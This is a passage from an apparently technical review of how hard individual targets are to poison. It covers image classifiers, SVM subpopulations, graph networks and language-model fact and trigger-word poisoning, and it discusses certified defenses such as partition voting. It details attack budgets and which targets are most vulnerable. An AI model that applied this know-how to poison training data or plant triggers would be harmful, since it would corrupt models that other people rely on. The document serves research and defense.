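A score might suit one attack better than another because attacks change the network in different ways. Shafahi and colleagues measured the angle between the final-layer decision boundaries of clean and poisoned networks. When the feature extractor was frozen, a single poison rotated the boundary by 23 degrees on average. When they trained all the layers with 50 poisons, the boundary rotated by only fractions of a degree. Instead, the target example's features moved from the region of its own class into that of the poison class.

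Neither Shafahi and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues connect this finding to difficulty scores, but the two may be related. If the feature extractor is frozen, the target's features cannot move, so the attack succeeds only if the boundary moves past them. A clean network's confidence reflects how far the boundary has to move. If all the layers can change, the poisons have to move the target's features along with their own, and success may depend on what the target and the poisons have in common. The history of clean predictions probably contains less information about this similarity.

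This inference fits the weak correlation between EPA and gradient matching on the 200 random planes, where the networks trained from scratch. The correlation for bullseye polytope was much stronger, but Xu and colleagues do not say whether those attacks targeted a frozen extractor. If those networks also trained from scratch, the inference cannot explain why the two correlations differ.

The difference between the angles may also come partly from the training settings. Shafahi and colleagues trained the final layer on the frozen extractor from random weights, with a learning rate of 0.01. That layer had more weights than there were training images, so even two clean runs could have ended at different angles. For the other experiment, they started from a trained network and trained it for only ten epochs at a learning rate about 540 times smaller, so the boundary had little opportunity to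 rotate. Repeating both experiments with the same settings, and measuring the angle between pairs of clean networks as a baseline, would show how much of the difference comes from the poison.

### Smaller and larger budgets

A 1% budget is enough to poison almost every dog image in CIFAR-10, so Xu and colleagues used this class to test whether EPA becomes more informative when the attacker has fewer poisons. They ran gradient matching at five budgets.

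| Budget | Poisoned images | ASR, high-EPA dogs | ASR, low-EPA dogs | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 96.3% | 98.8% | 2.5 |
| 0.75% | 375 | 96.3% | 100.0% | 3.7 |
| 0.5% | 250 | 73.8% | 96.3% | 22.5 |
| 0.25% | 125 | 58.8% | 95.0% | 36.2 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 26.3% | 66.2% | 39.9 |

The gap grows steadily as the budget shrinks. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/80, which fits ten dogs per group and eight trials per dog. With ten dogs per group, each of the two largest gaps is nearly three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain them. This supports the earlier explanation that the gap for dogs was small in the main experiment because the budget was too large.

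In the table, attacks with 50 poisons succeeded against low-EPA dogs 66.2% of the time. To match that rate against high-EPA dogs, the attacker would need between 125 and 250 poisons, or 2.5 to 5 times as many.

In the 2026 revision, Xu and colleagues raised the budget for the ten images with the highest EPA and lowered it for the ten with the lowest.

| Group | Budgets | ASR at those budgets |
|---|---|---|
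| High EPA | 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 3%, 5% | 63.8%, 70.0%, 77.5%, 71.3%, 72.5% |
| Low EPA | 0.1%, 0.25%, 0.5%, 0.75%, 1% | 70.0%, 97.5%, 97.5%, 95.0%, 100.0% |

The attacker needed 750 poisons to succeed as often against the high-EPA images as it did with 50 against the low-EPA ones. Using more than 750 brought no clear benefit. With a 5% budget, gradient matching altered 2,500 images, half of the poison class, and still failed more than a quarter of the time. Xu and colleagues conclude that how hard a target is to poison depends largely on the target itself, and that a larger budget cannot fully compensate for this difficulty.

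The plateau may instead reflect the limits of gradient matching, which aims all its poisons in a direction calculated on a clean network. If that direction works poorly for a particular image, adding more poisons may not help much.

Their other results also count against a purely intrinsic limit. A larger budget did compensate for high EPA among dogs, raising their ASR from 26.3% to 96.3%. In transfer learning, switching from feature collision to bullseye polytope raised ASR on high-EPA images from 1.2% to 49.8% without a larger budget, so resistance depends heavily on the attack as well as the image.

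The sweep also has too few images to show what makes up the plateau. An ASR of 72.5% could mean that seven of the ten images are poisoned almost every time and three almost never, or that each image is poisoned in about three quarters of the trials. In the first case, a few images resist this attack at every budget the researchers tried. In the second, the outcome depends mainly on the randomness of the victim's training. Publishing the ASR of each image would show which is closer to the truth, and attacking any resistant images with a second method at 5% would show whether they also resist attacks other than gradient matching.

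### A different network

VGG-13 is an older and simpler convolutional network than ResNet-18. Xu and colleagues attacked it on CIFAR-10 with two poison classes, one of which was "bird". The table lists the ASR for the other class first, then for "bird".

| Group | Gradient matching | Bullseye polytope |
|---|---|---|
| High EPA | 9.4% / 21.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| Middle EPA | 96.9% / 78.1% | 3.1% / 0.0% |
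| Low EPA | 100.0% / 100.0% | 68.8% / 65.6% |

The order is the same as for ResNet-18. Under gradient matching, the middle group is much closer to the low-EPA group than to the high-EPA group, which supports the earlier suggestion that EPA mainly identifies a resistant minority.

Bullseye polytope almost never succeeded against the high or middle group, so the experiment cannot show whether one is harder to poison than the other. This floor effect is the opposite of the problem with dogs at 1%, where nearly every attack succeeded.

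Trivial successes could explain part of the result for low-EPA images, because clean networks often misclassify them, but they cannot explain all of it. A clean network can assign an image to only one of the two poison classes, so if the same images were used for both, the rates of trivial success can add up to at most 100%. The measured success rates for bullseye polytope add up to 134.4%, so the attack must account for an average of at least 17 percentage points per class.

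These percentages are all multiples of one thirty-second, which suggests four images per group and eight trials each. That is enough to show a gap as large as the one under gradient matching, but not to estimate it precisely. Xu and colleagues do not say whether they calculated EPA from clean VGG-13 runs or reused the scores from ResNet-18. If they reused the scores, the result would be more useful to a defender, who could compute EPA once for several networks. Kwok and colleagues found that difficulty scores change with architecture, which is a reason to test reusing scores across networks directly.

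### TinyImageNet in the two versions

Changing the data set produced the most serious problem for EPA. TinyImageNet has 200 classes with 500 training images each. Xu and colleagues attacked VGG-16 networks at a budget of 0.05%, which is 50 images, or a tenth of one class. A 1% budget on CIFAR-10 is also a tenth of one class, so the two attackers are about equally strong by that measure. The targets all came from the first class, and the attacks aimed to have them misclassified as the second or third.

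In the first version of the paper, Xu and colleagues attacked the four images with the highest EPA and the four with the lowest, and wrote that the results again confirmed that EPA predicts poisoning difficulty. The 2026 revision adds a middle group and gives entirely different figures for the original two groups.

| Attack and poison class | 2025: high EPA | 2025: low EPA | 2026: high EPA | 2026: middle EPA | 2026: low EPA |
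|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, first | 18.8% | 81.2% | 65.6% | 84.4% | 25.0% |
| Bullseye polytope, first | 3.1% | 78.1% | 71.9% | 62.5% | 34.4% |
| Gradient matching, second | 53.1% | 100.0% | 78.1% | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Bullseye polytope, second | 34.4% | 78.1% | 59.4% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

Low-EPA images were easier to poison in all four comparisons in 2025, but in only one of the four in 2026. Xu and colleagues now list among the paper's limitations that EPA does not consistently correlate with poisoning difficulty on TinyImageNet. They also write that DPS is less predictive there, but give no figures for it.

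Both versions describe the same network, budget, classes and number of clean runs, and neither explains why the results changed. New random seeds alone are unlikely to have raised the average for the high-EPA images from 27% to 69%. The researchers may have selected different images or changed something in the attack or the training.

With four images per group, a few unusual ones can decide the outcome. The published mean and standard deviation for the first 2025 entry show that gradient matching poisoned one of the four high-EPA images in six of its eight trials and never poisoned the other three. The gap in the first row was about 2.6 standard errors in 2025 and 1.5 in the opposite direction in 2026. The revised figures are therefore weak evidence that the relationship reverses on TinyImageNet, but they are a good reason to withdraw the earlier claim that it holds there.

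Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to underfitting, meaning that the network has not learned even its training data well. They argue that 500 images per class are too few, so predictions fluctuate without much structure and EPA becomes unreliable. Elsewhere in the revision, they suggest that having more classes and less distinct features makes clean training less stable.

The amount of data per class cannot be the whole explanation, because EPA worked well in the transfer-learning experiment with only 250 images per class. But the frozen extractor in that experiment had already learned useful features from another data set, so the result does not rule out underfitting in networks trained from scratch. Noise in EPA also cannot fully explain the 2026 results, because random errors in a score weaken its correlation with ASR but do not by themselves turn a negative correlation into a positive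 one.

Alternatively, low-EPA images may often end up in a third class. Each TinyImageNet image has 199 wrong classes, and an attack succeeds only if the network predicts the poison class. An image that clean networks consistently assign to some other wrong class may have a very low EPA and still be hard to move to the poison class. EPA already had this weakness on CIFAR-10, and it may matter more with 200 classes.

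Several tests could separate these explanations, and the first three need no further attacks:

1. Report the training accuracy. If the networks classify nearly all their training images correctly, underfitting is not the problem.
2. Split the eight clean runs into two groups of four and compare the two sets of EPAs. If they rank the images very differently, the score is too noisy.
3. Count the classes that the poisoned networks gave to low-EPA images when an attack failed. Many third classes would support the last explanation.
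4. Vary the number of classes and the number of images per class separately. A researcher could train on CIFAR-10 with 500 images per class, and on ten classes of TinyImageNet with all their images, then repeat the attacks on many more targets.
5. Train for longer than 40 epochs. If underfitting is the cause, the relationship between EPA and ASR should become stronger as the networks fit their data better.

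### Attacks and attackers left out

Three attacks are a small sample of the known methods. Xu and colleagues left out convex polytope because each attack took more than an hour on their hardware, compared with 100 seconds for bullseye polytope and 40 seconds for feature collision. They also did not test *MetaPoison*, which works on the training process, as gradient matching does. Feature collision and bullseye polytope work on features, so testing *MetaPoison* would have shown whether EPA holds for a second attack that works on the training process.

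They also tested only white-box attackers. Attackers who have to practise on a substitute network succeed less often, but the average drop doesn't show which images become safe, and until someone runs the attacks we can only speculate. Success might fall most for high-EPA images, which are already difficult to attack, or for images whose vulnerability depended on details of one network. Because EPA averages over many clean networks, it might even predict black-box attacks better than white-box ones.

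Every attack Xu and colleagues tested replaced clean images with poisons. They did not test whether the ranking of targets stays the same when an attacker can only add images, which makes poisoning harder.

Xu and colleagues exclude backdoor attacks because they argue that success depends largely on the choice of trigger, the pattern that the attacker adds to the input, and not on the target example. A given trigger could still work better on some examples than on others, for instance depending on how sure the network is about their class. A score for backdoors would have to account for both the trigger and the example, but EPA includes nothing about the trigger.

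### Image generators and language models

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues examine whether some attacks on latent diffusion models, which generate images, are harder than others. In their attack, the attacker wants a model to learn the style of a copyrighted picture without training on that picture. The attacker alters an innocent-looking base image so that the model's internal representation of it resembles that of the copyrighted picture. Their target is a drawing of the Tübingen riverfront in the style of *The Starry Night*, and their base image is a watercolour of the same scene.

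As they blurred the base image more, the generated pictures lost more of the style, and with strong blurring the model learned nothing useful. The attack also failed for a second copyrighted picture with a simpler layout. They compared the generated pictures by eye, computed no difficulty score and reported no success rates. The blurring experiment varies the base image, which the attacker chooses. Only the comparison of two copyrighted pictures concerns the target, and it is too small to support their suggestion that differences between individual targets are a general phenomenon that extends beyond classifiers.

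For language models, the closest counterpart to a target example is a single fact. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the training of Qwen2.5 models on texts about 52 subjects in which some statements were false. They measured a model's preference between a correct answer $y^+$ and a false one $y^-$ to a question $x$ by

$$\Delta LL = \log p(y^+\mid x)-\log p(y^-\mid x).$$

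A positive value means that the model finds the correct answer more probable. This is the equivalent of a margin between two classes.

When a tenth of the statements were false, the models preferred the false answer 5 to 9% of the time, and when half were false, they did so 27 to 33% of the time. These shares of false statements are not comparable with a 1% poison budget, because the whole training text was about the chosen subjects. But the same exposure overturned some answers and left others intact, and concrete, widely known facts shifted more than specialized or time-specific ones.

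That seems to contradict the reasoning behind EPA, since a model should be surest of the facts it has seen most often. But a firmly held fact also has further to shift, so a large shift does not always mean the fact is easy to flip. Churina and colleagues did not test whether the preference before poisoning predicted which facts would flip. They computed the preference for every question throughout training, so they could run this test without training more models.

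*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) provides a first indication from false statements about capital cities. In one experiment, the smallest Qwen2.5 model still favoured the true capital after poisoning in 15 of 33 combinations of country and training seed. Without the false statements, the model had preferred the true capital by an average of 18.4 nats per token in the cases that later resisted and 16.4 in those that flipped. (A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a one-nat difference makes an answer about 2.7 times as probable.) After poisoning, the model favoured the true capital by only 0.15 in the resistant cases and the false capital by 0.30 in the others.

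The groups' average starting margins differ by two nats in the direction that EPA's hypothesis predicts, but poisoning shifted both groups by more than 16 nats. Without knowing the spread of the individual margins, we cannot tell from this difference whether the margin can predict which facts will flip.

It is also unclear whether a difficulty score for a language model should predict its answers to direct questions about a fact or the results of tasks that use the fact. In each game Tian and Rizoiu ran, they asked a model yes-or-no questions about groups of cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick a capital from eight cards. In their strongest poisoning condition, eight models favoured the false capital on 95.8 to 100% of direct questions, but the rule picked it in only 2.7 to 21.3% of games. In a weaker condition, facts that the smallest model still answered correctly accounted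 for 26 of the 63 games in which the pick changed from the true to the false capital. Poisoning can therefore succeed on a fact by one measure and fail by another. This problem doesn't arise for an image classifier, because its only output is a class.

Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, predict attack success for whole attack designs instead of individual prompts. Their attacker adds 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 ordinary ones so that a language model mentions a chosen name, place, animal or year whenever it performs a certain task, such as writing a poem. They trained a classifier on the results of 288 attack configurations to predict whether the success rate would be low, medium or high from features such as the length of the text and how many times each poisoned example mentioned the chosen word. The classifier was right 71.2% of the time on the same task with an unseen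 language model.

The classifier's accuracy fell to 47.9% and 37.8% on two other tasks, where attacks generally worked less well. After the researchers added the task's average input length as a feature, accuracy rose to 74.7% and 82.6%. They attribute the improvement to this feature, but they had also trained the new classifier on two tasks at a time, instead of one, and tested it on the third. Each task has only one average input length, so the classifier saw just two values of the new feature in training. Researchers would need to test many more tasks to show that input length itself predicts vulnerability.

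Unlike EPA, this classifier needs the results of earlier attacks, and a defender cannot use it to determine which of two poem titles is more vulnerable. Sun and colleagues did find one signal that requires no attack, which is how common a word is on the web. The more common fixed words, "birds" and "1997", were somewhat easier to insert than "Guatemala" and "Michael Jackson". But they used only these four, each from a different category, so their results cannot separate the effect of frequency from that of category.

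*ADMIT* (2025) describes an attack on automated fact-checking that poisons the documents a language model looks up when it answers. Claims on which the model's own knowledge conflicted with the retrieved documents were more vulnerable, with a success rate of 75%. This agrees with the idea that uncertain cases are easier to change, but the attack involves no training, so the result cannot confirm a score meant to predict the outcome of poisoned training.

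None of these language-model studies tests whether a score from clean training predicts how well attacks on individual facts or prompts succeed. A direct test could compute $\Delta LL$ at several checkpoints of a few clean training runs, count how often it is positive for each fact, and compare the resulting ranking with the ranking from poisoned runs. The count would correspond to EPA, and the average $\Delta LL$ to the area under the margin.

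### The same targets under several attacks

The experiments with different attacks all compare groups of images, so they don't show whether the same individual targets are vulnerable to each attack. Gradient matching and bullseye polytope could both succeed more often on low-EPA images but succeed on different ones. A defender needs to know whether this happens before relying on a score validated against a single attack.

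Xu and colleagues may already have the data for a first answer. They report how the ASRs of 200 random planes under each of the two attacks correlate with EPA, but not how they correlate with each other. Assuming that both attacks used the same planes, the published correlations $r_1=-0.144$ and $r_2=-0.511$ restrict the missing one only to the range

$$r_1r_2\pm\sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)},$$

which runs from −0.78 to 0.92. The two attacks could agree almost perfectly about which planes are hard, or disagree strongly.

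The transfer-learning results cannot settle the matter either, because bullseye polytope succeeded on nearly all low-EPA images. If both attacks used the same targets and poison classes, bullseye polytope must also have succeeded in at least 81% of the low-EPA cases where feature collision did, even if the two attacks had nothing else in common.

A better experiment would attack 200 randomly drawn targets with at least three methods, keeping each target's poison class the same across methods. The researcher would first set a separate budget for each attack that gives a mean ASR near 50%, to avoid both the ceiling seen with dogs and the floor seen with VGG-13. Bullseye polytope may need a much larger budget to reach that rate against networks trained from scratch, and it may not reach it at all. After removing trivial cases, the researcher would rank the targets by ASR under each attack and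 compare the rankings.

Chance in the victim's training would make the attacks seem to agree less than they do. If $r$ is the correlation between the targets' true success rates under two attacks, the expected correlation between the measured rates is about

$$r\sqrt{R_1R_2},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the shares of the variation in measured ASR that come from real differences between targets. With eight trials, a mean of 50% and true rates that have a standard deviation of 25 points, each share is about 0.73. Two attacks in perfect agreement would then show a correlation of only 0.73. Running two separate batches of eight trials for each attack would reveal its $R$, because the correlation between the batches estimates it directly.

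Running three attacks on 200 targets, with 16 trials each, takes 9,600 trials, less than a seventh of the number in the main EPA experiment. If the corrected correlations are high, a score that works for one attack should work for the others, and it would make sense to call a target hard to poison without naming the attack. If they are low, a high EPA means only that a target resists the attacks researchers have tried, and a defender would need a separate score for each kind of attack.

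## Why a small margin does not always mean an easy attack

A margin measures how far a target example lies from the boundary between two classes. It does not measure how strongly the clean training data hold that boundary in place, so two targets with the same margin can require very different numbers of poisons.

In a simple example, a vertical line separates two classes, and two points, A and B, both lie one unit to its right. B is surrounded symmetrically by a tight cluster of 50 training examples of its own class. A is alone, ten units farther up. An attacker can get A misclassified by pivoting the line around the point on it nearest B. A rotation of about six degrees puts A on the wrong side and hardly moves the line near the cluster. If no other examples lie close to the ends of the line, the classifier still gets all its training data right. To get B misclassified, the attacker needs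 a line with B on the wrong side. Any such line also puts at least half of B's neighbours on the wrong side, because they are arranged symmetrically around B. The poisons then have to outweigh at least 25 correctly labelled examples.

Removing B's neighbours would make B much easier to poison. But if the clean line stayed where it was, B's margin would not change. Its poisoning distance, the smallest gradient step that changes its class, would not change either, because it depends only on B and the clean weights.

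### Fifteen thousand attacks on groups

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, looked for properties that explain why some groups of examples are harder to poison than others. They attacked a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a straight boundary. An attack succeeded if the poisoned model misclassified at least half of the target group. In their earlier experiments, it had to misclassify the whole group, but a few outliers often determined the result. The researchers defined a group's difficulty as the size of the smallest successful poison set they found, divided by the size of the clean training set.

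Their attacker has more freedom than the clean-label attacker because it may add points with any features and any label. The main attack, from Suya and colleagues, starts from a target model that already misclassifies the group. The attacker trains a model on the clean data and the poisons chosen so far. It then adds the point whose loss under this model most exceeds its loss under the target model, and repeats.

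For the synthetic data, Rose and colleagues drew two classes of points in a plane. They used 13 distances between the class centres, 11 levels of random labelling and ten random seeds, which gave 1,430 data sets. They divided each data set into 16 clusters and treated the negative-label points in each cluster as a group. Of the 21,908 non-empty groups, they excluded 9,591 for which the clean model already made the error the attack aims to cause, leaving 12,317.

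They also used the Adult data set, which contains census data for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Here each group consists of people with lower incomes who share up to three characteristics, such as type of employer and level of education. After the same exclusion, 2,736 groups remained.

Rose and colleagues compared how hard each group was to attack with four properties: the clean model's accuracy on the group, its loss on the group, the group's size, and how much the loss on all the clean data must rise before a model misclassifies the group. Only the last correlated strongly with difficulty, and it did so in both the synthetic and the census data. They plot the correlations but give no coefficients in the text.

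Two groups from one of the synthetic data sets closely resemble points A and B. They are similar in size and about equally far from the boundary, and the clean model classifies both perfectly, yet one took half as many poisons to attack as the other. Rose and colleagues explain that a group close to the boundary can still be hard to attack if confidently classified clean data surround it, because the attacker cannot move the boundary past the group without also moving it past the surrounding data.

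The poor results for accuracy and loss are weaker evidence against margins than they seem. An SVM normally uses the hinge loss, which is zero for every example far enough on the correct side of the boundary. A group just beyond that point therefore has the same loss, and the same 100% accuracy, as one several times farther away. Rose and colleagues describe accuracy and loss as related to the average margin, but they did not test the average margin. The pair of similar groups shows that distance can fail as a predictor, but one pair is not enough to estimate how often that happens.

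### The rise in clean loss

Let $L(D_c,w)$ be the total loss of a model with weights $w$ on the clean data $D_c$, and let $w_c$ be the clean model's weights. For a group $G$, the loss-difference score is

$$\Delta_G=\min_{w\in W_G} L(D_c,w)-L(D_c,w_c),$$

where $W_G$ is a set of candidate models that each misclassify at least half of the group. A small $\Delta_G$ means that some model makes the wanted error and still fits the clean data almost as well as the clean model does. In the drawing, the score is small for A and large for B.

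The number of poisons an attack needs can depend heavily on which model the attacker aims for. Rose and colleagues attacked the same group twice, each time aiming for a different model that misclassified all of it. They needed 87 poisons to get half the group misclassified when they aimed for the model with the lower clean loss, and 647 when they aimed for the other. The group's margin, size and surroundings were identical in both attacks, so the difference must come from the target models. Aiming for the model with the higher clean loss meant using poisons to change the boundary in ways unrelated to the group.

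The minimum number of poisons that Suya and colleagues derived helps to explain this result. If one ignores the penalty on large weights, a set of poisons $D_p$ that produces the weights $w$ must satisfy

$$|D_p|\ \ge\ \frac{L(D_c,w)-L(D_c,w_c)}{\max_{x,y}\big[\ell((x,y),w_c)-\ell((x,y),w)\big]}.$$

The numerator is the rise in clean loss. Suya and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how many poisons their attack needs to come within a given distance of its target model. This limit increases with the same rise in clean loss.

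The strong correlation is partly a result of how the study was designed. Rose and colleagues measured difficulty with an attack whose target models were chosen for their low clean loss, and they computed the score from the same set of models. For that attack, theory already links the score to the number of poisons. The groups might rank differently under an attack with other target models, or with none in particular. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that they measured difficulty only through existing attacks and that stronger ones could change the results.

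The score is also limited by the quality of its candidates. In 3,736 of the 12,317 synthetic cases (30%), the most efficient attack came from a second round, in which the attacker aimed for a model produced by the first round, so the original candidates were not the best available targets. On the census data, this happened for only three of the 2,736 groups.

### What the score costs

A defender can compute the loss difference without running a poisoning attack, but has to fit models that make the error the attacker wants. Rose and colleagues trained theirs on data with flipped labels, aiming for error rates on the group from 50% to 100% in steps of five points. This is practical for a linear SVM. For an image classifier, a defender would need at least one fit for each pair of target image and poison class, or at least 90,000 fits for the CIFAR-10 test set. The 100 clean training runs that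 Xu and colleagues used for EPA are enough to score all 10,000 test images.

Deep networks raise a more serious difficulty. A straight line cannot move past B without moving past B's neighbours, but a network with millions of weights can often change its prediction for one image and leave its other predictions almost unchanged. The clean loss might then rise so little for every target that researchers could not use the score to rank them. They could limit how much the network changes by allowing only a few training steps or updating only the final layer. The budget lower bound of Xu and colleagues, which also involves the clean data, in effect allows only one step.

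### When the position of a group matters

Groups vary more in difficulty when the model can separate the classes well. When the clean model's accuracy was at most 70%, most groups were easy to attack and differed little, because many examples already lie near the boundary and a slight shift is enough. When accuracy was higher, the groups varied widely. Rose and colleagues illustrate four groups from a poorly separated data set, ranging from the easiest to the hardest, and even the hardest took only 70 poisons for 2,000 clean examples, or 3.5%. In a well-separated data set, four such groups took from just over 5% to just under 36%.

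The same pattern appears in CIFAR-10, where cats and dogs are the hardest classes to classify and among the easiest to poison. It does not explain why EPA failed on TinyImageNet, even though Xu and colleagues suspect the classes there are poorly separated. Success rates varied widely, but they should have been uniformly high if poor separation made all the images similarly easy to poison.

Pooling all the synthetic data sets could also exaggerate the correlation between the loss difference and difficulty. Both tend to be high in a well-separated data set, so they could correlate across the pooled data even if the loss difference did not predict difficulty within any single data set. The census results are more convincing in this respect because they all come from one data set.

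Rose and colleagues also looked for an explanation of attack difficulty that a person could understand without fitting any models. For each group, they took all the people who match its description and calculated the share with high incomes, which they call the ambient positivity. Among groups that the clean model classified perfectly and that made up 1 to 2% of the training data, those with a higher share tended to be easier to attack. The attacker wants the model to predict a high income for the group, and similar people who really have high incomes already shift the model's decision boundary in that direction.

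But ambient positivity leaves much of the variation unexplained. When Rose and colleagues compared only groups with a share between 0.2 and 0.3, difficulty still varied considerably. They also compared two groups of women in clerical jobs, one with the census relationship status "not in family" and the other "unmarried". The groups are similar in size and the clean model classifies both perfectly, but the first has a difficulty of 0.07 and the second 0.02. With 15,682 training examples, those difficulties correspond to roughly 1,100 and 300 poisons.

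For an image, the equivalent of ambient positivity would be the share of poison-class images among the training images with the most similar features. A defender could calculate this share for each poison class from one clean network. Neither Rose and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested this measure.

### From groups to single images

A group differs from a single target example in ways that affect the comparison with EPA. Rose and colleagues formed their groups from the training data, so the members' correct labels make the attack harder. The target example in targeted poisoning is a test image and does not have this effect. Requiring an attack to misclassify only half of a group also hides differences between its members. The outliers that determined the results of the earlier experiments suggest that these differences can be large, and a score for single images has to predict them.

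EPA also contains more information than a margin. Since the target is not in the training data, a network can classify it correctly only by generalizing from other examples. If many similar training images share its class, networks will probably learn to classify it correctly early in training, and in nearly every run. Suppose each training run tilted the line in the drawing by a few random degrees. A would often end up on the wrong side and B almost never would, so EPA would correctly mark A as the easier target. This may partly explain why EPA distinguished between planes with almost the same final confidence.

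Even so, EPA measures how often a prediction changes under random variation, while the loss difference measures the least effort needed to change it deliberately. An image could have a high EPA and still be easy to poison if it has few training examples nearby but lies in a region where the boundary rarely moves from one clean run to the next. This could explain why some of the planes with the highest EPAs were easy to poison, but nobody has computed loss differences for them.

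The SVM experiments cannot settle the matter, because a linear SVM has essentially one best solution for a given data set. Runs from different starting weights end with the same boundary, so repeating them does not measure how stable a prediction is. Rose and colleagues tested the accuracy and loss of one finished model, so their negative results do not refute EPA.

Rose and colleagues suggest that their conclusions may carry over to neural networks if the features preserve the important spatial relationships between examples. This is most plausible for transfer learning with a frozen feature extractor, where only a linear classifier is trained. Yet a confidence-based version of EPA clearly separated easy from hard targets in that setting. A score that leaves out how much an attack would worsen the fit to the clean data can therefore still work well for the most extreme images. This effect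 on the fit probably matters more for images with similar scores.

### Margin-sorted targets in graph learning

Research on graphs is closer to targeted poisoning in some ways, because the attacks have single targets and the models are neural networks. A graph consists of nodes joined by links, such as scientific papers joined by citations. A graph neural network classifies each node from its own features and those of the nodes around it. Before the victim trains the network, an attacker can poison the graph by adding or removing links or by changing features.

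Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, introduced an attack of this kind called Nettack. They targeted test nodes that a clean model classified correctly, choosing the 10 with the largest margins, the 10 with the smallest and 20 at random, and repeated this for five random splits of the data. For each target, they allowed two more changes than it had links. They counted any misclassification as a success, a looser rule than in the image experiments.

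This selection could have tested whether margins predict difficulty, but Zügner and colleagues report the results for all 40 targets together. Splitting the results by margin would have been uninformative for their direct attack, which changes the target's own links and features. On a citation network called Cora, that attack reduced the share of correctly classified targets from 90% to 1%. Even if every target that survived had a large margin, the attack must have succeeded on more than 90% of the large-margin targets. Their indirect attack, which changes only other nodes, is more like targeted poisoning and left 67% of targets correctly classified, so splitting its results by margin would have been a useful test.

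Later work copied the selection without adding the comparison. *Graph Information Bottleneck* (2020) uses Nettack on 40 targets chosen in the same way and reports their average accuracy. *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (2018) targets every node in Cora and measures its margin before and after poisoning, but groups the results by number of links. Nodes with few links were easier to misclassify, even though the attacker could make more changes to nodes with many links. A network averages over a node's neighbours, so one false link has less influence on a node with many true links. The number of links measures support from the surrounding data that a margin does not measure directly.

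The most direct comparison of possible predictors favours margins. *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attacked a graph network and then tested which properties of a node distinguished successful attacks from failed ones. It compared the margin, the number of links and three other measures of a node's position in the graph. In most cases, the margin and the number of links were the most informative. However, this analysis used an evasion attack, so the victim did not retrain and the boundary did not move. A margin should work best under those conditions, because the clean data cannot pull the boundary back.

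Some attackers already rely on margins when they poison a graph. *Cost Aware Untargeted Poisoning Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes an attack that tries to cause as many errors as possible and gives the most weight to nodes with small positive margins. It recalculates the weights during the attack instead of following a fixed ranking, which the paper warns could be suboptimal because nodes and links affect one another's predictions.

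In *Topological Effects on Attacks Against Vertex Classification*, Miller, Çamurcu and colleagues (2020) separated targets with large margins from those with small ones, and also varied how much support the targets got from the training data. They ran Nettack against networks trained on a random 10% of the nodes, and against networks trained on nodes chosen for their many links to the rest of the graph. For random targets under indirect attack, the attacker often needed twice as many changes with the better-connected training sets, and sometimes four times as many.

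With random training nodes, the targets with the largest margins were less vulnerable because they started so far from the boundary, although their margins fell faster under attack. For small-margin targets, a fall in margin that took 10 changes with random training nodes took about 20 with better-connected nodes. But these targets crossed the boundary after about the same number of changes in both cases, because they had little distance to cover. In these experiments a very small margin did mean an easy attack, and support from the training data mattered more for targets that started farther away.

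## Guaranteed bounds and removal counts as alternatives

EPA and the other scores from clean training can rank test examples, but they cannot prove that a given number of poisons is too small to change a prediction. The budget lower bound comes closest to such a proof, but it applies to only one set of weights. A developer willing to change the training method can get a proof, known as a certificate, for each test example.

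### Votes from separate parts of the data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into $k$ disjoint parts and trains a separate network on each. The networks vote on the class of each test example. Because each training example belongs to only one part, inserting or deleting an example can change at most one vote.

This holds only if an attacker cannot disturb the other parts indirectly. Levine and Feizi therefore assign each image to a part using only the image itself, by adding up its pixel values and taking the remainder after dividing by $k$. They also sort the images within each part and fix the random seed, so an untouched part always produces the same network.

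Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$. The attacker does best by moving votes from the winner to the runner-up, and each move narrows the gap by two. The prediction therefore cannot change if the total number of insertions and deletions is at most

$$\bar\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor.$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival class comes earlier in the list of classes and 0 otherwise, because ties go to the earlier class.

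Suppose 200 networks vote on a CIFAR-10 image, with 140 votes for "plane" and 60 for "bird". Moving 40 votes produces a tie at 100, which "plane" wins because it comes first in the list of classes. The certificate is therefore 40, and an attacker needs at least 41 changes. If the counts were reversed, "plane" would still win the tie, so the certificate for "bird" would be 39.

The targeted attacks described earlier alter existing images. An altered image counts as one deletion and one insertion, because its new pixel values may place it in a different part. A certificate of 40 therefore covers only 20 altered images.

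The same reasoning gives a separate bound for each poison class. If the 60 losing votes were split into 50 for "bird" and 10 for "ship", an attacker would have to move at least 45 votes to bring "bird" level with "plane", and at least 65 for "ship". The certificate uses the smallest of these bounds.

A certificate holds against every attack method within its limit, known or unknown. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoor attacks, provided that the trigger does not fool networks trained on clean data. But it protects whichever class wins the vote, even if that class is wrong. Like DPS, it needs no true label and can make a consistent mistake look secure.

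### The cost in accuracy

More parts allow larger certificates, but each network then learns from less data. Levine and Feizi report the median certificate as the number of changes at which half of all test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Data set | Parts | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
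| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |

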